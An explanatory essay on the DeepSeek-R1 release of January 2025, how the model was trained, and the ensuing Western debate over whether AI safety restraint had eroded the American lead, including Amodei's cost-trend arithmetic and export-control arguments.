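# DeepSeek-R1 and the Western debate over AI safety restraint

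## What DeepSeek released, and the three weeks that followed

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, meaning that DeepSeek trained it to write out a long chain of steps before it answers. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had released the first well-known model of this kind, o1, in late 2024. R1 came close to o1 on many tests and cost users far less, and anyone could download, run and modify it.

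The release set off a dispute in the West about AI safety. By mid-February the chipmaker Nvidia had suffered the largest one-day loss of market value on record, OpenAI had promised to bring releases forward, and the US vice-president, J.D. Vance, had told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Some people concluded that Western developers were losing their lead over China because of their caution, and could no longer be so cautious. Others answered that R1 was about what people should have expected from the fall in AI costs, and that caution had little to do with it. Both sides were often vague about what the caution consisted of, and there was less of it in January 2025 than one would think from the debate.

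### How DeepSeek built R1

DeepSeek began in 2023 as a side project of Liang Wenfeng, whose hedge fund High-Flyer used AI to trade, as Mok recounts in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. In December 2024 the company released DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose chat model. V3 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights) and uses 37 billion of them for any one piece of text. DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3's base version.

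DeepSeek's researchers describe that further training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). They used reinforcement learning, a method in which a model produces attempts, some rule scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. Their first experiment, R1-Zero, used nothing else. For each question the model wrote sixteen answers. A program then scored each one by fixed rules: it compared the result of a mathematics problem with the known solution, ran computer code against test cases, and checked that the model had set its reasoning apart from its final answer. What counted in training was how an answer did relative to the other fifteen:

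advantage = (reward of this answer − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four of the sixteen answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training shifts the parameters towards the four right answers and away from the twelve wrong ones, with a cap on the size of each update. If all sixteen are right, or all wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a base model that can already solve some hard problems some of the time, which may be why similar attempts two years earlier had done much worse.

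R1-Zero had no human-written solutions to imitate during this stage, but its score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. (*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) gives 71.0%, apparently from an earlier version of DeepSeek's paper.) As training went on, its answers grew longer and began to include checks and new attempts that nobody had programmed in.

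On 25 January, five days after the release, researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology reported that they had copied the training method on a small scale. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on only 8,000 mathematics problems, and according to Mercer and colleagues, its AIME score rose from 16.7% to 33.3%.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek started with a few thousand readable worked examples and ran the reinforcement learning again, adding a reward for keeping to one language. It then trained the model to imitate a larger set of selected answers, about 800,000 according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of such methods. A last round of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, which other models scored because no fixed rule can determine whether an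 answer is helpful or harmful.

R1 did have safety training, though both its admirers and its critics tend not to mention it. The training used a model that scored responses for harmlessness, itself trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. *DeepSeek-R1* rates R1's safety as moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The paper concedes that users can trick R1 into producing plans for making explosives, and that anyone who trains the public model further could weaken its protections.

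### The terms of the release

DeepSeek (2025) announced "Performance on par with OpenAI-o1" and published R1's weights under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and sell the product. That makes R1 an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. DeepSeek called it "fully open-source", which overstates its openness because the company did not release its training data.

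Along with R1's weights, DeepSeek released six smaller models that it had made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It also changed its user agreement to let customers distil R1 in the same way, according to the press release reproduced in English in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*. Users could read R1's chain of reasoning, whereas OpenAI hid o1's.

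R1 was also much cheaper to use than o1. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI charged $15 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) sent to o1 and $60 per million it returned, while R1 cost $0.55 and $2.19, about a twenty-seventh as much. The sum of about $6 million that circulated as R1's training cost was DeepSeek's figure for the final training of V3, and it left out earlier research and experiments.

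For safety, the open weights matter most. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for abuse and cut off the users responsible. In its newsletter that winter, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, noted that Google had closed the accounts of state-backed hackers who misused its Gemini model, but that nobody can do the same to a person who runs R1 on a private machine. DeepSeek also cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

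### What safety restraint consisted of in January 2025

From here on, "safety restraint" means any voluntary or legal step that slows, limits or sets conditions on building or releasing an AI model for the sake of safety. When R1 appeared, the leading Western developers were subject to five main kinds of restraint, most of it voluntary.

The most developed was the safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for such abilities, compared the three detailed frameworks then in existence, those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). All three name abilities that could lead to catastrophe, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon, and set a threshold for each. They require tighter security and stricter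 release conditions as a model nears a threshold, and describe when the company would stop development or release. OpenAI's version graded risk as low, medium, high or critical. The company could release a model only if its grade, with safeguards in place, was medium or below, and could develop it further only if the grade was high or below. OpenAI had graded o1-preview, the early version of its reasoning model o1, as medium, the highest grade that allowed release, for its ability to help experts plan the reproduction of known biological threats.

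The companies' safety frameworks were worded too loosely to bind them tightly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded the policies of twelve developers at the end of that year, found the commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or to establish whether it had kept its word. The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted every best practice found among its peers would have scored 54%.

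Many of these documents stemmed from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company agrees to assess risks before releasing a model and, where appropriate, during training, and to define thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. It promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risk below them. The promise is strong on paper, but it is voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists one Chinese developer, Zhipu, among the signatories, but not DeepSeek.

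The signatories had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks, so the deadline fell while R1 was in the news. In March, METR (2025) counted twelve published frameworks, ten of them from the original sixteen signatories. Zhipu and the French company Mistral were among the six signatories missing from the list.

Companies also tested models before release, mostly on their own. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a small government body, access to major new models before and after release. NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, describes joint research and feedback on possible safety improvements but mentions no power to delay a release.

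OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept the weights of their best models private. It is debatable whether this belongs on the list, because a company that sells access to a model has a commercial reason not to give it away and would probably withhold the weights even without safety concerns. But the safety reason is also real, and officials took it seriously. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, recommended that the government work out which models should be tested before their developers make the weights widely available. No such testing was required in January 2025, and Meta and Mistral had been publishing weights for some time.

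President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Secretary to make companies report which of the most powerful models they were training, how they protected the weights, and what they had found when they tested the models for dangerous uses. Until the Secretary set other criteria, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. The reporting rules did not require companies to get approval or observe a waiting period.

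Even if an American company had built R1, the order, which imposed the only American legal duty on the list, would not have covered it. A common rule of thumb puts the compute for training, meaning the processing power it uses, at six operations per active parameter per token. V3 had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, which gives about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the order's threshold. The step from V3 to R1 added comparatively little. In Europe, the EU's AI Act was already law, but its duties for general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025.

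### Export controls are a different thing

Much of the early commentary on R1 was about US export controls rather than AI safety restraint. Since October 2022 the United States had limited the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, a slower chip that complied with the rules, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of them. Washington extended the limits to cover the H800 a year after introducing them.

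Export controls restrain a rival, while safety restraint is what developers and governments impose on their own side. The two are easy to confuse because both come up whenever people ask whether American policy "worked". In *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, data fellow Yasir Atalan began by saying that R1 had arrived "contrary to what export controls promised" and went on to call for a more targeted system. Mok drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same facts. He wanted the controls kept and strengthened, pointing out that DeepSeek had bought its chips before the rules tightened and itself named the shortage of compute as its main constraint. Their disagreement has no bearing on whether OpenAI lost time by testing o1 for biological risks.

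Export controls are indirectly connected to the debate over restraint. If they preserve an American lead, and a lead gives developers time to be careful, then weak controls leave less room for restraint. This argument concerns how much restraint a country can risk from now on. The claim that past restraint had already reduced the West's lead needs separate evidence.

### From 20 January to 14 February 2025

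- 20 January: DeepSeek releases R1. On the same day, his first in office, President Trump revokes Order 14110, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records.
- 21 January: Trump announces Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on AI infrastructure.
- 27 January: DeepSeek's app is the top free app in Apple's US store, in the account of Reuters' *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025); other outlets date its rise to the weekend before.
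- 27 January: Nvidia's shares fall by 17%, and recover about half of the loss the next day.
- 27 January: Trump calls DeepSeek a "wakeup call for our industries" and also a "positive development", both quoted in Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models*.
- 27 January, at night: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praises R1 on X and adds "we will pull up some releases", as The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’* reports.
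- 29 January: OpenAI suggests that DeepSeek may have distilled its models without permission.
- 31 January: OpenAI releases o3-mini, a small reasoning model.
- 2 February: OpenAI announces Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports.
- 7 February: the British government adds new signatories to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* page.
- 10–11 February: governments and companies meet in Paris for the AI Action Summit, where Vance speaks on the second day.
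- 14 February: Britain renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

The dates only partly support the idea that R1 caused these changes in Western safety policy. Trump revoked Biden's order on the day of the release, a week before the market fall, so R1 can hardly have been the reason. The new Seoul signatories joined when alarm about DeepSeek was near its peak, which counts against a general retreat from restraint. The order of events doesn't settle whether R1 prompted Altman's promise, the Paris speech or the British renaming.

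The episode may have shown that safety restraint had put the West at a disadvantage, or it may mainly have changed what people believed. The first interpretation is right only if R1 was really close to the frontier (the most capable models of the time) and the West had lost some of its lead to safety frameworks, tests and reports. Good engineering in Hangzhou could instead have narrowed the lead, or the lead could always have been smaller than people assumed. The second interpretation requires only that investors, executives and officials took R1 as proof that caution had held the West back and then acted on it, which they could have done even if testing had never delayed an American model by a day.

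## The view that restraint had become too expensive

On 27 January 2025, the day Nvidia's shares fell, Ben Thompson wrote in his technology newsletter, Stratechery, that America could either add to its defences against China, for instance by widening the limits on chip sales, or compete. "Stop wringing our hands, stop campaigning for regulations", he advised, and he told companies to get rid of whatever did not help them win. Thompson thought OpenAI was still ahead, since it had already demonstrated o3, a much stronger reasoning model than R1. But DeepSeek had come close and had given its model away, and to him that made years of American worry about AI look like wasted effort.

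Many people made a similar case over the next few weeks, mostly in a sentence or two. Written out in full, it goes like this:

1. A rival that Western rules do not bind has nearly caught up.
2. With so small a lead, each delay for the sake of safety gives some of it away.
3. Losing the lead would be worse for safety and freedom than moving fast.
4. So governments should cut safety rules, and companies should cut their voluntary delays.

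In Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, estimated the American lead at three to six months, because R1 was about as good as o1, which was some four months old. Lehane (2025), writing to the White House as OpenAI's head of global affairs, called the lead "not wide" and narrowing. Thierer (2025), a fellow at the R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington, went further and told a House subcommittee that China had caught up, citing new models from Alibaba, Tencent and Manus, all released within two months of R1.

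Sacks also gave the second premise its best-known wording. He posted on X that President Biden's executive order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order* quotes this line with his answer, "Obviously not." The asymmetry matters because a delay that affected both sides equally would leave the lead roughly unchanged.

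In R Street Institute's *Ramifications of China's DeepSeek Moment, Part 2*, Thierer ruled out an agreement between the United States and China to slow down together. He wrote that the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly developed biological weapons on a huge scale, and he saw little reason to trust a Chinese promise about AI any more than the Soviet one. The Seoul commitments give his argument modest support at best, since France's Mistral was as late with its safety framework as China's Zhipu.

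The third premise is mostly about freedom. Rampell (2025), in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*, argued that whoever controls AI will control the answers to questions such as what happened on 4 June 1989, the date of the Tiananmen Square massacre. Thierer pointed out that DeepSeek censors R1 to suit the Chinese Communist Party, and feared that Beijing would export its controls along with its technology. A second argument is about safety. Lehane wrote that DeepSeek's models more readily explain how to commit identity fraud and other crimes. Unlike the argument from freedom, this one is hard to reconcile with the conclusion. If an American lead is worth having because American developers take more care, then a developer that gives up care to keep the lead gives up part of the reason for wanting it.

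### The Sputnik comparison

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, supplied the slogan for this view in a post on 26 January: "Deepseek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment" (Hetzner, 2025, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*). Sputnik 1, the satellite that the Soviet Union put into orbit in October 1957, did little more than transmit beeps, as Andreessen's colleague Rampell recalled, but it frightened the United States into a crash programme that put men on the moon by 1969.

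The comparison conveys urgency but doesn't favour any particular policy, and the history behind it involves public spending and new federal agencies. Rampell told that history and then called for "low regulatory burdens". Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader and former head of the Senate's working group on AI, used the same comparison to ask for more government action. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Schumer (2025) warned on 27 January that America would fall behind unless Congress "led the way", as he had been urging it to do before R1. In *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*, he added that a country behind China on AI would be behind everywhere, and he asked both parties for legislation and investment. He accepted that China was catching up and that losing would be terrible, but he didn't blame safety rules or cautious companies.

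Huw Roberts, in RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, thought R1 was a poor parallel to Sputnik because a real Sputnik moment would require China to surpass American capabilities, which R1 had not done. The phrase stayed in use anyway. Liu and Widder (2026) observe in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* that Washington and Silicon Valley again asked who was winning when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026.

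### Regulation as the cost

Critics of restraint did not always object to the same kind. Sacks objected to regulation, specifically Biden's order. He had an interest in doing so, since Trump had revoked the order a week earlier and R1 made that decision look prescient. The Lexington Institute's *Trump Cleans Up AI Policy to Beat China* likewise praised the president for seeing the danger in government overreach.

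The weak point in these arguments is the assumption that DeepSeek had worked free of such burdens. Fortune (2025) pointed out in response to Sacks that China had recently adopted its own AI rules. Rampell, who agreed with Sacks, gave evidence that undermines the assumption further. By his figures, the number of start-ups founded in China each year fell from 51,302 in 2018 to about 260 in 2024, and he blamed Chinese regulation and a more restrictive business climate. If he was right, DeepSeek nearly caught up while based in the more restrictive country.

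Free-market groups worried more about rules that did not yet exist. In R Street Institute's *Ramifications of China's DeepSeek Moment, Part 3*, Thierer called the growing patchwork of state and local rules perhaps the greatest policy threat to American AI. He cited a count of well over 600 AI bills in February 2025, Lehane gave 781 in March, and by April Thierer's figure was almost 1,000. These were only proposals, and many had nothing to do with the dangers that safety frameworks address. The R Street Institute describes its mission as promoting free markets and limited, effective government, so it would probably have opposed most of these bills whatever DeepSeek did. Sacks had adopted the same position by January 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that he worried aloud that 1,200 different state laws could lose America the race.

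### OpenAI's submission of March 2025

The most detailed statement from a leading developer came on 13 March 2025, when OpenAI answered the White House's request for ideas on its coming AI Action Plan. Lehane wrote that R1 was noteworthy as "a gauge of the state of this competition", not for its abilities, which were at best equal to those of several American models. He said the Chinese state subsidised and controlled DeepSeek, but he gave no evidence, and the company had grown out of a private hedge fund.

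Lehane listed four Chinese advantages. Beijing can gather money, data and energy quickly, and it can pressure countries that want its infrastructure loans to adopt its AI. American states were writing their own AI laws, which are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. Chinese developers could also train on copyrighted material that American companies might lose the right to use. The point about state laws supports the second premise with an explanation that Sacks's post lacked, which is that the burden is unequal because courts and regulators can reach only one of the competitors.

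OpenAI proposed that companies work voluntarily with the federal government, perhaps through a "reimagined" AI Safety Institute, sharing knowledge of their models and helping it test for national security risks. In return, they would get protection from state laws on the security of frontier models. Lehane's example of such a law was SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and made them liable for some catastrophic harms. The governor had vetoed it in September 2024, so OpenAI had not lost any of its lead by complying with it.

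OpenAI also used DeepSeek to argue for much else that it wanted. Lehane wrote that without a right to train on copyrighted works "the race for AI is effectively over", and he asked for faster permits for power lines and more government purchases of AI. He wrote that a transmission line takes ten years or more to complete, and that a federal security approval takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months commercially. He gave no similar figure for safety rules and didn't blame OpenAI's own testing or safety framework for delays. The submission is good evidence of what OpenAI feared and wanted in March 2025, but it doesn't show that safety restraint had slowed the company.

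### Company caution and closed weights

Thompson's complaint was broader. He had attacked Biden's order in 2023, but he thought the problem had started with the companies, whose leaders warned about AI while building it and lobbied for rules that would keep competitors out. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, made a related complaint. In a memo to Google's AI staff, covered in PYMNTS's *Google Co-Founder Pushes AI Team to Work 60-Hour Weeks*, he wrote that "the final race to AGI is afoot" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, would match people at most tasks) and told them to stop "building nanny products" overloaded with filters. Brin had an obvious commercial interest in better products. But filters mainly determine what a finished model will answer, so they may drive users to a competitor without delaying the next model.

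It is less clear whether Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI supplied training data to AI developers, held this view. He wanted America to "race faster" and tighten export controls, but named no safety measure it should drop.

By July 2026 Thompson's criticism had become more specific. Marginal Revolution's *Words of wisdom on Chinese AI and our responses* (2026) quotes him urging looser limits on cybersecurity work with Fable and Sol, models from Anthropic and OpenAI. He argued that the laboratories' alarm had left American companies dependent on China for their defences. This harm is different from lost time, because a cautious company can stay ahead and still push its customers towards Chinese models.

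Thompson also objected to keeping model weights secret. In 2019 OpenAI had held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. Six years later anyone could download a far better model from DeepSeek, and Thompson asked how much innovation the secrecy had prevented. Altman partly conceded the point within the week. Rampell agreed with Thompson and wrote that Biden's policy against open models had "ended up just limiting America's lead". He was wrong about the policy, because the order's reporting duty neither capped training nor stopped anyone from publishing weights. Thierer, who also wanted America to win in open models, acknowledged that the Biden administration had generally supported them. Andreessen Horowitz also had a financial interest in open models. Kowatek's *How DeepSeek changed Silicon Valley’s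 AI landscape* reports that the firm had invested heavily in companies that build on or publish them, including Mistral and Databricks.

The case for publishing weights fits the four-step argument least well. Keeping weights private slows everyone who would have built on the model, including Chinese companies, without slowing the developer itself, which looks like a reason for secrecy if a lead is valuable. Thompson answered that secrecy couldn't have kept the lead for long, and that AI's dangers were a reason to have many models in many hands, since "there is no stopping this train". Thierer answered that Chinese systems will fill the gap if America restricts its own. Both may be right, but their answers rest on the futility of withholding weights and on who gains influence, and hardly at all on months lost to safety.

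### What slowed American developers?

The obvious objection to this view is that R1 showed DeepSeek had good engineers, but not how much further OpenAI would have got without its safety tests.

Thompson's own technical explanation of DeepSeek's efficiency did not involve safety. He wrote that American laboratories had spent little time making training efficient because Nvidia kept selling them better chips, whereas DeepSeek had to work around the slow links between its H800s. Lina Khan, who had chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, blamed weak competition. *How to Respond to the Chinese AI Challenge*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes Khan's argument that the big technology companies had stayed dominant by buying out rivals and so risked falling behind foreign ones. OpenAI (2025) wrote to the White House again in October and welcomed the Action Plan's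 recognition that the lead depends on "chips, data, talent and energy".

Those who think restraint had become too great a disadvantage can reasonably reply that their argument does not depend on safety work having caused the lead to shrink. A given delay takes up a larger share of a smaller lead. A month of testing is about 4% of a two-year lead and 25% of a four-month one.

The harm from a month of testing depends on whether development continues during the tests. Suppose America starts four months ahead and China keeps up its pace. If a developer trains its next model while testers examine the last one, each model comes out a month late, and the lead in released models falls to three months and stays there. If all development stops during testing, the developer loses another month with every model, and the lead is gone after four models. Only the second case would justify much alarm, and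 neither Sacks nor Thierer said which one he had in mind. A small lead also makes every other delay more harmful, so it is a reason to shorten the longest delays first, and those may not be the ones for safety.

Some safety work may even help a country compete. With DeepSeek's leaked chat histories and weak safeguards in mind, another essay from the R Street Institute argued that leadership in AI also depends on having the most secure and trustworthy systems. It recommended more security research and governance in proportion to risk.

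For the argument to go through, all of the following have to be true:

- R1 was close to the best American models in general, and DeepSeek or other Chinese developers could stay close.
- Safety restraint had cost Western developers a noticeable amount of time, or was about to, and Chinese developers carried no similar burden.
- Cutting restraint would lengthen the lead. It might not, because Thompson thought DeepSeek had probably distilled American models, in which case a faster American release also gives Chinese developers a better model to learn from sooner.
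- Losing those months of lead would do more harm than releasing models with less testing.

The last of these got the least attention. Thierer and Rampell described at some length what Chinese dominance would mean, but in their essays on R1 neither weighed it against the harm a badly tested American model could do.

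## The view that R1 was on trend and the shock was to perceptions

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, thought most people had misread R1's low cost. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from late January 2025, he argued that DeepSeek had done roughly what could be expected from the steady fall in AI costs. If he was right, R1 is weak evidence that caution had slowed American developers, because a capable company following the leaders would have reached that point at about that time anyway.

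### Amodei's three steps

Amodei began with scaling laws, the finding that models get steadily better at a wide range of tasks as developers spend more on training them. In his example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%.

Developers also keep finding ways to get more from the same compute, and each discovery shifts the whole curve. One that doubles efficiency cuts the cost of the 40% model to $5 million and the 60% model to $50 million. According to Amodei, every leading company regularly finds small gains of about 1.2 times, sometimes one of 2 times, and occasionally one of 10. In 2020 his team estimated that better algorithms made a given ability 1.68 times cheaper each year. He guessed that the figure was now about 4, partly because the old estimate left out hardware. Companies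 rarely keep the savings, because a smarter model is worth so much to them that they spend the same amount or more to train one.

Finally, Amodei argued that reinforcement learning, the stage that turns a base model such as V3 into a reasoning model such as R1, had its own scaling curve. In early 2025 every company was near the bottom of that curve, where spending $1 million instead of $100,000 produced huge gains, so anyone with a strong base model could match o1 cheaply. Amodei called this a "crossover point" and expected it to pass quickly, once companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on reinforcement learning. He therefore considered V3 the real innovation and thought that R1, which caused the alarm, mostly repeated what OpenAI had done.

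### The arithmetic

Amodei accepted DeepSeek's figure of about $6 million for V3's final training run and compared it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he said had cost Anthropic "a few $10M's" to train. The calculation goes like this:

1. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote. If costs fall 4 times a year, an equally good model should by then have been 3 to 4 times cheaper.
2. V3 was not equally good. Amodei put it about 2 times lower on the scaling curve, meaning that a model of V3's quality would have cost half as much as Sonnet even without any progress.
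3. Four times two is eight, so a V3 that cost an eighth as much as Sonnet would have been "totally normal".

Amodei declined to give Sonnet's exact cost. V3 was eight times cheaper only if Sonnet cost about $45 million. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was only about five times cheaper, which may be why he judged DeepSeek "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

The factor of eight is somewhat generous because it uses the top of his range and counts the months up to his essay, although DeepSeek had trained V3 in November and December. Only 7 to 10 months separated the two training runs. At a fourfold fall per year, costs would drop over that time by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2, or 4.5 to 6.3 after the doubling for quality. On this stricter count, V3 is still on trend if Sonnet cost $30 million but clearly ahead if it cost $50 million, and nobody outside Anthropic can check which figure is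 closer.

The yearly rate matters just as much, and Amodei's figure of 4 was a guess. The research group Epoch AI puts the fall in the compute needed for a given level of performance at about 3 times a year, in *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*. With Amodei's 9 to 12 months, the three rates give:

| Yearly fall in cost | Equally good model | Model weaker by 2 times |
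|---|---|---|
| 1.68 times (2020 estimate) | 1.5 to 1.7 times cheaper | 3.0 to 3.4 times cheaper |
| 3 times (Epoch AI) | 2.3 to 3 | 4.6 to 6 |
| 4 times (Amodei's guess) | 2.8 to 4 | 5.7 to 8 |

The guess looks reasonable given the figures in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim. Better algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months, they write, and hardware performance for the same money doubles every two years. Together, these gains reduce the cost of training a model of a given capability fourfold each year (2.8 × 1.4). Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* uses the same eight-month halving and concludes that training a model as good as GPT-4 should have cost about $3 million by early 2025, so DeepSeek paid nearly twice the expected amount. These are probably not independent confirmations, because Epoch AI's threefold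 annual fall is also a halving about every eight months.

A comparison with Meta makes DeepSeek look better than it should, because Meta was well behind the best practice of the time. According to Epoch AI, V3 matched or beat the largest Llama 3 model, released only five months earlier, with about a tenth of the compute. Epoch AI still thought the improvement "should not be viewed as highly unusual". Its *What went into training DeepSeek R1* attributes V3's advantage over a smaller Llama 3 model to design improvements that Llama lacked.

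### What the trend leaves out

Amodei said that DeepSeek had come close to matching "US models 7-10 months older" for a good deal less money, though nowhere near the ratios people were quoting. David Sacks put the American lead at three to six months, but he was comparing R1 with o1, while Amodei was comparing V3 with Sonnet. They could both be right, since the reasoning stage was new and cheap to copy, while a good base model still took longer.

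Amodei did think it was new, and "geopolitically significant", that a Chinese company was the first to demonstrate the expected fall in cost. This concession is larger than it may seem, because a cost trend predicts roughly what a model of a given quality will cost at a given date, but not who will build it. Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, recalled in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t* (2025) that many observers had thought OpenAI's reasoning method was years ahead of any foreign competitor. They were wrong, and R1 gave them good reason to change their minds.

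Some of the people who called R1 unsurprising may have been speaking with hindsight. Ball could show that he had expected something like R1, because he had bet on a Chinese copy of o1 within three months. The AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz confirmed the bet in *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store* and agreed that somebody was bound to copy o1. But he didn't think that what was public when o1 came out should have led anyone to expect a model this good this soon. A few days later, in *DeepSeek Don't Panic*, he left readers to judge how many of the people now calling R1 unsurprising had really been unsurprised.

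Huw Roberts argued in his RUSI commentary that Western companies already knew many of DeepSeek's techniques and had experimented with them. Because DeepSeek published its models, those companies could adopt the rest and use them with far more compute. He thought China was more likely to get ahead by using cheap models across its economy, which Americans might be slow to notice.

### Why R1 drew attention when V3 had not

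If V3's cost was the real news, the alarm came a month late. Thompson pointed out in Stratechery that many of the revelations behind the panic, including the training cost, had come out with V3 over Christmas. Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* says the response to V3 was muted because the field had already moved on to reasoning models. R1 then gave DeepSeek a reasoning model of its own.

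DeepSeek also had a free app with no advertisements. Mowshowitz's *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store* quotes an estimate of 300,000 downloads a day, about as many as Claude's app had in the whole previous month. Users could watch the model reason, which Platformer's *DeepSeek is also a design story* called a "surprise hit". Amodei suspected that this was one of the main reasons for the attention, and believed R1 was the first model to offer it. Mowshowitz pointed out that Google's Gemini Flash Thinking had shown its reasoning weeks earlier, and hardly anyone had noticed. So visible reasoning can't have been enough by itself to attract that attention, and the free, well-designed app was probably a large part of the reason.

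R1's price and timing also added to the shock. Looking back in *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment*, Mowshowitz wrote that people had compared the computing cost of one training run with the entire budgets of American laboratories, which he likened to comparing one shopper's spending on apples with another's spending on all food. R1 came out just before a series of American releases, and within two weeks it was clear to him that the American laboratories were still ahead.

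One item on his list bears directly on safety restraint. DeepSeek released R1 as soon as it was usable, with little safety testing and with known faults that it fixed only in May. The public was therefore comparing DeepSeek's newest work with American work that was some months old. If the leading company tests for longer, the gap between released models is smaller than the gap between what the companies can build, so American testing may have caused part of the narrowing that alarmed people. How large a part depends on how long the tests took.

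Benjamin Pajot of Ifri, a French institute for international relations, thought DeepSeek worried Americans mainly because it was Chinese. In *A “DeepSeek Moment”?* (2025) he noted that American researchers had built an open reasoning model with similar performance for less than $50, and that almost everyone ignored it. The comparison is loose, because $50 can pay only for some final training on a model somebody else has already built, whereas DeepSeek had built its own. But Pajot is surely right that an American R1 would have caused less alarm.

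American officials' own confidence had left them open to a shock. On 13 January the Biden administration published its AI Diffusion Framework, rules meant to control the global spread of advanced chips and models. R1 came out a week later. *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025) says that in that week American policy swung "from extreme confidence to creeping self-doubt".

The reaction to DeepSeek's next version gives some idea of how much of the shock was perception. The company updated R1 in May 2025, and Epoch AI's tests, which Mowshowitz reproduces, found the new version better than the original. It scored 76% against 72% on a set of doctoral-level science questions, and 66% against 53% on a mock version of the AIME. Mowshowitz could find no article about the update in the Washington Post or the Wall Street Journal, and he took the silence as a sign that January's panic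 had been an overreaction. He has a point, but by May OpenAI's o3 was scoring 84% on the same mock competition, so people may have been responding sensibly to DeepSeek being further behind the frontier.

### The dispute over export controls

Amodei wrote his essay mainly to defend export controls, which he thought R1 made more important. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. He thought cheaper training would not lower those totals, because companies would spend the savings on better models. American companies would have the chips. If China had them too, it might direct more of its talent and money to military uses and take the lead. If it did not, the United States and its allies would be ahead, and because AI can help build better AI, a temporary lead might become lasting.

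He also had to explain how DeepSeek had managed so well under the controls. Citing press reports that it owned about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth around $1 billion, he guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the big American developers had. He wrote that DeepSeek was not much more constrained by chips than they were, and that the controls were not the main reason for its inventiveness. He also wrote that the controls were working, and reconciled the two claims by saying that the controls were meant to keep millions of chips out of China, not a few tens of thousands. His position is coherent, but it implies that R1 hardly tested the controls and so is not evidence for or against them.

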